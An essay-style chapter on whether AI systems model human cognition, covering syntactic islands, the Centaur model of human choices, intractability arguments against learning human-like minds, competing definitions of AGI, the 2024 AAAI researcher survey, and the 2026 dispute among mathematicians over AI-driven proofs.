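Some of the best evidence that people and language models differ comes from sentences such as "What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?" English speakers reject it. Linguists call the phrase "the claim that humans need" an *island*, because a question word can't move out of it. The same restriction applies to quite different sentences, such as "It is syntax that engineers ignore the claim that humans need". In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt accept that language models have learned about islands in some questions. But they report that models don't reliably extend the restriction to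 other constructions, and sometimes treat evidence for an island in one construction as evidence against it in another. Children seem to treat all these constructions as cases of one pattern.

Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, objects to judging models by how well they conform to one school's theory of language. The objection is reasonable if the question is whether a model can use language. But Lidz and Howitt ask whether it has learned language the way people do. The restriction is a good test of this, because speakers' judgements show that it exists whether or not Chomsky's explanation of it is correct.

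Critics also say that language models can learn languages no human could. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by training models on altered English, for example with the words shuffled or with a marker placed exactly four words after each verb. Every altered language was harder for the models to learn than English. Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the study hadn't compared impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases, which is the contrast that interests Chomsky's followers. Better comparisons are possible, and *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) presents the models as useful for making them.

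People can learn some "impossible" rules too. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers real rules of Italian and invented rules that no known language uses. The participants learned both kinds about equally well and quickly. But activity in Broca's area, a brain region important for grammar, rose with their accuracy only for the real rules. So the same level of performance can come from different processes, even within one person.

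Work by Yair Lakretz and colleagues is a counterexample to the claim, made by the critics Jeffrey Heinz and Jonathan Rawski, that language models have discovered almost no new phenomena and have explained nothing of theoretical importance. Lakretz and colleagues examined a neural network and found that only a few of its units tracked whether a distant subject was singular or plural. They reasoned that such a mechanism should have trouble when one agreement sits inside another, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", and should fail mainly on the inner pair, "man" and "holds". They predicted that people would show the same pattern. When they tested people in 2021, people did make more mistakes on the inner pair, though they did better than the network.

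### Centaur

Psychologists have long wanted a single model that covers more than one kind of behaviour. A typical theory of how people choose between gambles doesn't describe how they learn or plan. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover all of these with a language model called Centaur.

The researchers collected the results of 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people had made more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each session as text, including the instructions and everything the participant had seen, chosen and won. They then trained Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the next choice. They left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

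Binz and colleagues scored each model by its loss, the average error in predicting participants' choices, so lower is better. A model that gave each of two options a probability of one half would score 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
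| A choice of three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A model that gave the actual choice a probability of 64 per cent every time would score 0.44, and one that gave it 57 per cent would score 0.56. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The comparison somewhat favours Centaur, because it could use a person's earlier choices to adjust its predictions for that person, whereas each specialised model had to use a single set of parameters for all participants.

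Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play some of the games on its own. In one, it earned about as much as people and explored unfamiliar options to a similar extent. In another experiment, it predicted people's responses with 64 per cent accuracy but those of an artificial player with only 35 per cent. Its internal activity was better than Llama's at predicting brain scans of people doing one of the tasks, but for people reading sentences the improvement was barely detectable.

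These results make Centaur an excellent predictor within the range of experiments it covers. The published criticisms are mostly about what can be concluded from that. Orr and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur is a unified model of behaviour that contains no account of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) tested other language models on the task with the new story. All of them did better than the specialised psychological model, and the difference between Centaur and one general-purpose model, Llama Maverick, was small enough that it could have been due to chance. If several models with different training predict people's behaviour about equally well, their predictions can't show which of them works like a person.

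Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave Centaur tasks on which human limits are well known. It could repeat back as many as 256 digits, so it fails Stuart Sutherland's requirement that a psychologist's model share the human limit of about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University changed the instructions so that a participant would have had to behave differently, or removed them so that a participant couldn't have known what to do. Centaur still predicted the original choices quite well on several tasks. It had probably learned patterns in the sequence of answers, which it could use without understanding the task.

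### Using Centaur to find an explanation

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a theory that people can understand. In the experiment they chose, people compared two products that four experts of differing reliability had each rated good or bad. A separate language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis from the data that people choose the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert only in a tie. This rule fitted the data better than the three theories in the original study, but much worse than Centaur.

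The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule got wrong. In all of them, the participant had chosen the product with fewer good ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert. Suppose only the best expert rates product A well, and only the two worst rate product B well. Under the proposed rule, B wins two to one. Another simple method gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A wins 1 to 0.375. If people average the two methods, A gets 1 and B gets about 1.19, which is close enough that many would choose A.

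A model that averages the two methods, with the balance fitted to each person, predicted the choices as well as Centaur did. It scored 71.7 on a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur and 181.7 for the first rule. The explanation is in the model's short formula, which a psychologist can read and test on new participants. Centaur's contribution was to show that the first rule's errors weren't just noise.

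This is a good answer to Chomsky's worry about prediction, because a machine that predicts the scene outside the window would be useful to physicists if it helped them find which of their own errors were avoidable. But it means giving up the claim that Centaur is itself the theory.

### Van Rooij's case against building minds

Van Rooij and colleagues think that treating working systems as models of people has made cognitive science worse. They call the mistake *makeism*, the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it. Newell, Shaw and Simon came close to it in 1958, when they ranked their program's success above their other evidence. Van Rooij and colleagues want AI to go back to helping psychologists build theories. They also offer a proof that machine learning could not produce a human-like mind in any practical amount of time.

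The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She has to find a program that responds as a person might slightly more often than a program that guesses. Van Rooij and colleagues make her job easier in several ways:

- Her data contain no errors or bias.
- She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented.
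- A suitable program of limited size is sure to exist.
- She needs to succeed only some of the time.

They show that even this problem is *intractable*, which means that the work needed grows so fast with the complexity of the situations that no realistic computer could keep up. The proof uses another problem that theorists already knew to be hard. In that problem, one gets examples of inputs and outputs, and a promise that either a short program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One has to decide which. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method, anyone could run it on those examples and check whether the resulting program beat the coin. That would solve the hard problem quickly, so she can't have such a method. (Like nearly all results of this kind, it assumes that a large class of hard problems has no fast solution, which almost all theorists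 believe but nobody has proved.)

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the argument by van Rooij and colleagues. In the problem they prove to be hard, the examples can follow almost any pattern a computer could produce, including ones that a cipher has scrambled. Human behaviour is much more orderly; chess players, for example, make legal moves. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which theorists have known since the 1980s. To extend this result to human behaviour, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that it is one of the patterns that are hard to learn.

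Guerzhoy argues that if the proof were sound, the same steps would show that no machine could learn to sort ImageNet's photographs, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A repaired proof would need an exact definition of "human-like". It would also have to account for the fact that every learning method favours some patterns over others, and may happen to favour the right ones. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is feasible.

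The objection seems decisive against the proof. Recent results also count against van Rooij and colleagues' prediction, drawn from the proof, that any system produced in practice would fail to meet even Dr Ingenia's low standard. Language models respond as a person might far more often than chance in a very wide range of situations. A defender could answer that the theorem is about how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so success at a particular size doesn't contradict it, but then the theorem can't support a forecast about the next few decades either.

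The case against makeism still holds because it doesn't depend on the theorem. A machine that sorts cards perfectly doesn't show whether people use Anna's method, and a machine that imitated human conversation perfectly wouldn't show whether people converse by the same method as the machine.

Van Rooij and colleagues recommend stating exactly what a mental ability is supposed to compute, then checking whether any brain could compute it. For example, one theory is that people keep their beliefs consistent by checking every combination of true and false. Forty beliefs have about a trillion combinations, so a psychologist can reject the theory as it stands without an experiment. Van Rooij and colleagues also accept computer simulations as a way to find out what a proposed mechanism could do. But they are too quick to dismiss trained systems as "decoys". Lakretz's network and the study of product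 ratings both helped researchers learn something about people without anyone having to believe that the machine was a mind.

### Evidence of a shared procedure

To find out whether a machine works as people do, researchers need to look beyond its score and examine cases where different procedures should produce different results.

*Errors* are the easiest evidence to collect. *Bridging Minds and Machines* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of GPT-4 with 1,907 people on tests of understanding other minds. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs and indirect requests, but had trouble recognising when someone had said something tactless. An average over all the tests would have hidden this difference.

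Similar errors are harder to interpret. GPT-2 made its mistakes with verbs after singular subjects, and in 1991 Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller found that people are also more likely to make mistakes after a singular subject followed by a plural noun, as in "the key to the cabinets". The model and people may keep track of subjects in the same way, or GPT-2 may have learned how often people write the wrong verb, since its training text included their mistakes. This doubt is stronger for Centaur, because its makers trained it on human choices. Newell and Simon didn't have this problem when they compared the General Problem Solver with a student's commentary, since they hadn't fitted the program to data from thousands of students.

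*Response times* can separate procedures that give identical answers, as they do for Anna and Ben. Most language models spend about the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question, so little can be learned from their speed. Binz and colleagues instead measured how uncertain Centaur was about each choice, since people usually take longer over uncertain ones. Statistical models based on this uncertainty accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in people's response times, compared with 75 per cent for Llama and 77 per cent for the specialised models. All three figures include consistent differences between people, which the statistical models fitted separately, so Centaur's uncertainty explains only part of the 87 per cent. Models that write out their reasoning can be compared with people more directly. In 2025 Andrea de Varda and colleagues found that such models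 tend to write more tokens on the problems that take people longer.

Damaging a system may be the most revealing test, because the effects depend on how the system is organised inside. Some people develop a reading disorder called deep dyslexia after a stroke. They might read "bed" as "cot", an error of meaning, but they also make visual errors, such as reading "cot" as "cat". It seemed odd that nearly all of these patients made both kinds of error, as if each had suffered two separate injuries. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice trained a small network to connect written words with their meanings, then removed some of its connections. The network made both kinds of error wherever they removed connections.

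In Hinton and Shallice's network, similar spellings and similar meanings both affect where the activity settles, so damage at any one point can make it confuse words that are spelled alike or words with similar meanings. They trained it on only 40 words, and it can't be a full account of reading. But they didn't train it on patients' errors, so its mistakes are evidence that the patients' reading depends on a similar arrangement.

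## How researchers and companies now define the field's purpose

In 1991, Hinton and Shallice published their study of dyslexia in a psychology journal. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which became the field's standard textbook. Researchers who accept its definition of AI can work in the field without studying how people think.

### Russell and Norvig's four definitions

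Russell and Norvig sorted earlier definitions of AI by whether they concern thinking or behaviour, and by whether the standard for a machine is human performance or an ideal of *rationality*, which means doing the right thing given what one knows.

| | Judged against people | Judged against rationality |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Newell and Simon's comparison of GPS with a student | Programs that draw correct conclusions by logic |
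| Acting | Turing's test | Programs that choose the action with the best expected result |

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defines AI by the goal of acting rationally, rather than thinking rationally or thinking or acting like a human. In their terms, AI researchers build *rational agents*, where an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them.

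Suppose a delivery program must choose between a motorway and some side roads. The motorway takes 20 minutes nine times out of ten and 80 minutes the tenth time, an average of 26. The side roads always take 30. If the program's goal is to minimize the average travel time, the motorway is the rational choice. If the customer pays only for parcels that arrive within 40 minutes, the side roads are the rational choice, because the motorway misses that deadline one time in ten.

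A psychologist would want to know which road people take and why, including why one driver has avoided the motorway since a terrible traffic jam. Someone building rational agents can treat that driver's choice as a mistake without explaining it.

Russell and Norvig had two main reasons for choosing rationality as their standard. It has an exact mathematical definition that applies to any agent, whereas human behaviour is adapted to the particular conditions in which people evolved. Rational action also includes more than logical reasoning, since a person who snatches a hand off a hot stove does better than one who stops to reason about it.

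This standard may be the closest AI has to the aerodynamics Michie wanted, because it applies to both brains and machines. But it defines the best action without explaining how anything with limited time could find it. The rational move in chess is the one that does best against perfect play, and for most positions no person or computer can work that out. Russell tried to solve this problem by looking for the best program a given machine could run, an idea close to Simon's bounded rationality, but he could prove results only for fairly simple tasks.

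In the 2020 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig criticised the assumption that designers can give a machine the right goal. They wanted machines that stay uncertain about what people want and learn this from people. Their definition of the field therefore refers to people again, though mainly to their preferences and much less to how they think.

### Separate meetings

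By 1979, researchers who wanted to explain minds had an alternative to AI in cognitive science. The Cognitive Science Society held its first meeting that year, and American AI researchers founded their own association. AI also kept dividing into subfields. A machine learning workshop in 1980 grew into the conference now called ICML, computer vision had its own conference from 1983, and neural-network researchers started NIPS in 1987.

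Even attempts to reunite AI's subfields produced new specialities. The AAAI presidential panel's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025) describes how this happened with *multi-agent systems*. Around 1990, some roboticists wanted to combine planning, reasoning, learning and vision in a single agent, while other researchers wanted several AI systems to solve problems together. By the late 1990s they had their own conferences and journal. Many then took up game theory, the mathematics economists use to study how self-interested parties interact, and produced many results but few applications.

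Cognitive science didn't reunite the two aims either. Few universities have a department for it. Rosenbloom and Forbus explain that its students usually train to a world-class standard in one discipline's methods and acquire a working knowledge of the others. This is a sensible way to finish a doctorate on time, but a student who wants to build programs and test them on people still has to choose which of the two skills to master.

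A set of lecture slides, *Intelligent Behavior in Humans and Machines*, argues that the field's drift away from experiments on human reasoning made it harder to build machines with human-level intelligence. That argument is much less convincing now, because companies have since built very general machines with little help from such experiments. Their success also defeats any defence of psychology that rests only on its usefulness for building better machines.

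AAAI's statement of purpose has hardly changed. The association still says it aims to advance the scientific understanding of "the mechanisms underlying thought and intelligent behavior and their embodiment in machines", a goal that McCarthy and Newell could both have endorsed.

### Companies take up the founders' goal

Some academics had held on to the larger ambition. According to Boston Review's *Knowledge Collapse*, Edward Feigenbaum, who promoted expert systems, called computational intelligence "the manifest destiny of computer science" more than twenty years ago. But it was companies that made it an official goal and funded it.

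Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes a 2022 statement that gives the company's long-term aim as "to solve intelligence", followed by "developing more general and capable problem-solving systems", or AGI. The second phrase makes clear that DeepMind meant to build systems, although "to solve intelligence" alone could describe a scientific theory, which would fit Hassabis's doctorate in neuroscience.

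OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. It announced that it would advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2018 charter it defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Both companies took up the aim of building intelligence, which Nilsson and Minsky had accused academic researchers of dropping, but neither promised to explain how people think.

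### Ability or economic value

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in whether they measure what a machine can do or what its work is worth. Legg, with Marcus Hutter, had proposed the purest definition by ability in 2007, three years before he co-founded DeepMind. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and gave it a formula:

intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V

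V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simpler environments count for more, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has four times the weight of one that takes 12. The formula has no term for people or jobs. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can always find the shortest description.

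A group at Google DeepMind led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a more practical scale in 2023. It grades a system by what share of skilled adults it matches across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, had earlier suggested a physical test, in which a machine must walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee.

OpenAI's charter contains the best-known definition of AGI based on economic value, and Nilsson's employment test is of the same kind. Suleyman later proposed a more directly financial test, in which a machine has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. The most directly financial definition was in a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

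Two imaginary systems make the differences easier to see. The first does any desk job better than a professional but has no body. The second only places advertisements and earns $100 billion.

| Definition | The desk worker | The advertising program |
|---|---|---|
| Morris's group | AGI | Not AGI |
| Wozniak | Not AGI | Not AGI |
| OpenAI's charter | Depends how much valuable work is done at desks | Not AGI |
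| The reported agreement | Only if it is profitable enough | AGI |

The advertising program is plausible. Google's parent company made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising on services such as search, and hardly anyone would call that business a general intelligence. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, which leaves the panel to decide what the term means.

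Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue that no definition can avoid value judgements, because "intelligence", like "health", is a term of approval as well as description. Leaving out physical tasks implies that they matter less, and counting only paid work implies the same about caring for a relative. They are right, but a definition can involve a value judgement and still be precise enough to test.

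### Products beside the mission

OpenAI was unconstrained by financial return only until 2019, when it set up a company that could take investors' money, with a cap on what they could earn. In 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares. DeepMind's founders sold it to Google in 2014. Google later merged it with another of its AI laboratories, and the combined group makes the Gemini models that Google builds into its products.

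By 2026 both companies were selling the same models that they presented as steps towards AGI. Under OpenAI's definition, there isn't much conflict between making money and pursuing AGI, because a job that a customer hands over to a model brings in money and counts as progress. A company that wanted to understand intelligence would find it harder to combine that aim with making money, since a model can bring in just as much whether or not anyone knows how it works.

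The mission also affects which demonstrations a company pays for. Few customers need a proof of a famous theorem, but solving such a problem is very good publicity. According to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, AI companies have spent heavily on mathematics because they think a machine that can prove theorems is on the way to reasoning about anything.

### Six objections to AGI as the guiding goal

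Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a paper for ICML, made the fullest case against organising the field around AGI. They describe six traps:

1. *Illusion of consensus.* People use the same term and assume that they want the same thing.
2. *Bad science.* Nobody can refute a claim of progress towards something undefined. The vagueness also makes it easier to pass off a useful tool as a scientific finding, or to present a result that turned up by chance as one the researchers had predicted.
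3. *Presumed neutrality.* Researchers treat the choice of goal as technical when it depends on what people value. Legg and Hutter's kind of universal intelligence is one of the examples.
4. *Goal lottery.* Luck and money can decide which goal wins. Most researchers neglected neural networks for decades while industry poured money into expert systems.
5. *Generality debt.* Developers who promise a machine for everything can put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality", from handling many tasks to surprising people, and two of them go back to a 1965 paper on which Newell was an author.
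6. *Exclusion.* Very few people can afford the computation, so very few have a say. Experts in other fields, and the people who will have to live with the results, mostly don't.

They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once and let more people help to choose.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the objection that the field could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. Morris's group had already tried this, separating disagreements about what AGI is from disagreements about when it will arrive and what it might do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps they describe. But they answer that people usually like AGI because it unites the field behind one vision, which they don't want, and that no careful definition will remove the hype from words like "intelligence".

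They suggest that if the field insists on a single goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings, which is at least as vague as AGI. They say there are established ways to find out whether a technology meets people's needs, but those methods work for specific things like a hearing aid or a tax form, just as tests work for particular abilities.

They also don't consider a reply that has become stronger since they wrote. One general model now serves a huge number of specific goals, so researchers who want better translation or medical advice may gain more from a general system than from an equal share of the money. This weakens the case for spreading resources evenly, but it doesn't answer the first objection. When two companies needed to define AGI in a contract, they reportedly had to use a sum of money.

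### What AI researchers told the AAAI panel

In the summer of 2024 Francesca Rossi of IBM, then AAAI's president, recruited 24 experienced researchers, including Brooks, Etzioni, Forbus, Kambhampati and Russell, to review the state of the field. The panel also surveyed AAAI's community, and 475 people responded. About two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research. About a fifth of all respondents were students, and more than half were in North America.

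The sample therefore contains few of the people who build the largest models. Respondents also chose their topics, so 55 per cent answered the questions about reasoning and only 31 per cent answered those about robots and bodies.

The respondents' views of the field's purpose are not much like the companies' missions. Only 23 per cent put the direct pursuit of AGI first, according to TechSpot, while 77 per cent gave priority to systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. But 70 per cent opposed halting AGI research until full safety measures exist. Of those who answered the questions about robots and bodies, 80 per cent thought that ideas from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy would help.

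In the most quoted result, 76 per cent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* gives this as a share of all 475 respondents, but people could skip topics, so the number who answered this question was probably smaller.

Several of the answers have dated quickly:

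| Answer in the survey | How it looks at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 62 per cent thought human-level reasoning would need at least half of the techniques to be symbolic | Overtaken. Language models solve major open problems in mathematics, and symbolic programs mostly check the proofs |
| 69 per cent saw promise in groups of language-model agents solving problems together | Borne out |
| 76 per cent doubted that scaling current approaches would produce AGI | Much weaker, but hard to settle without an agreed definition |
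| About 60 per cent doubted that anyone would soon solve the problem of false or untrustworthy answers | Still reasonable |
| 75 per cent thought that a lack of rigour in evaluation was holding research back | Still reasonable |

Mathematicians rely on the proof checkers, which are symbolic, and a defender of the first answer could point to this. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one. On the second answer, Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents had worked together on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

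The doubts about scaling are hard to judge because it isn't clear what "current approaches" included. Developers were already using reinforcement learning to train models to reason when the survey took place, and much of the later progress came from doing more of that, so anyone who thought these methods were close to their limit was wrong.

Some of the panel's facts were out of date before its report came out in March 2025. The panel noted that in December 2024 the best models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. By February 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was answering 62.5 per cent correctly.

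### The mathematicians' declaration

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems in many parts of their subject, but objected to companies using those problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. Within five days, more than 7,200 people had signed.

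Mathematicians had been worrying about this for months. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, was milder and placed AI in a long history of technologies that had changed mathematics. In July Terence Tao, one of the medallists, told the International Congress of Mathematicians that the subject needed to ask philosophical questions about its goals (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). Tao had long been optimistic about AI and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI. By September he was accusing companies of racing to build powerful systems "regardless of their actual value to society" (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, 2026).

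The argument depends on how solving a problem used to lead to understanding. Nobody could solve a famous mathematical problem without new ideas, so a solution was good evidence of understanding. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until they fitted into a textbook, and students learned by working on easier problems. Once a machine can produce solutions directly, people may skip that work.

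Someone can even learn a lot by failing. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, remembers trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. He started with cubes, hoping to show that the difference between two neighbouring cubes is never itself a cube, and wrote out the differences, then the differences of those:

| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
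| Differences again | 12, 18, 24 |
| And again | 6, 6 |

The last row is always 6, which is 3 × 2 × 1. He found that the last row for fourth powers is always 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and that the pattern continues for higher powers. This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but it helped him understand difference sequences far better when a teacher later covered them. A boy who had asked a machine for the proof would have got it without discovering the sequences.

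Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, still wouldn't sign. He thinks mathematicians range from those who seek understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand, and he didn't want to tell the first group that they had the wrong temperament.

Gowers's own research repeats AI's history on a small scale. His group at Cambridge tried to get computers to prove interesting theorems by working out how people do it, which is roughly what Newell and Simon had wanted. Language models then learned to prove such theorems without any of the group's insights. Gowers says the group has had to accept the bitter lesson and has lost one of its main motivations. He still thinks it is worthwhile to find out how people prove theorems, but he now has to justify the work as research about people.

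Two other replies appear in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have for decades rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. He thinks it is odd to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for being good at producing it. AI researchers already had the same problem with benchmark scores before companies took over the field.

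Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who wrote about rigour in AI, expects the medallists' objections to seem less convincing over time. He argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. For example, mathematicians use the classification of finite simple groups even though its thousands of pages are too much for any one person to absorb fully. That is a good point, but his comparison with navigation is weaker. Satellites have replaced the great skill once needed to find a ship's longitude, and nobody misses it, but sailors only wanted to know where they were, whereas the medallists say they want explanations.

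The dispute shows that even in mathematics, where certainty and understanding had seemed hardest to separate, a checked proof can leave no doubt that a theorem is true while no one understands why. The medallists are probably too quick to assume that this gap will last, since people can study a machine's proof, and a machine that finds proofs may become good at explaining them.

But the comparison with AI has limits. A machine's proof is about what mathematicians study, so it gives them a true theorem and a text they can search for ideas. Psychologists got much less from Deep Blue's games, which were not about how Kasparov thinks. Mathematics was also a settled discipline, with its own textbooks and ways of training students, before the companies arrived. The founders of AI had four aims and no such discipline, and it was largely AI researchers themselves who stopped asking how people think.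 Those who kept asking could move to psychology or cognitive science, whereas mathematicians who want to know why a theorem is true have no neighbouring department to join.
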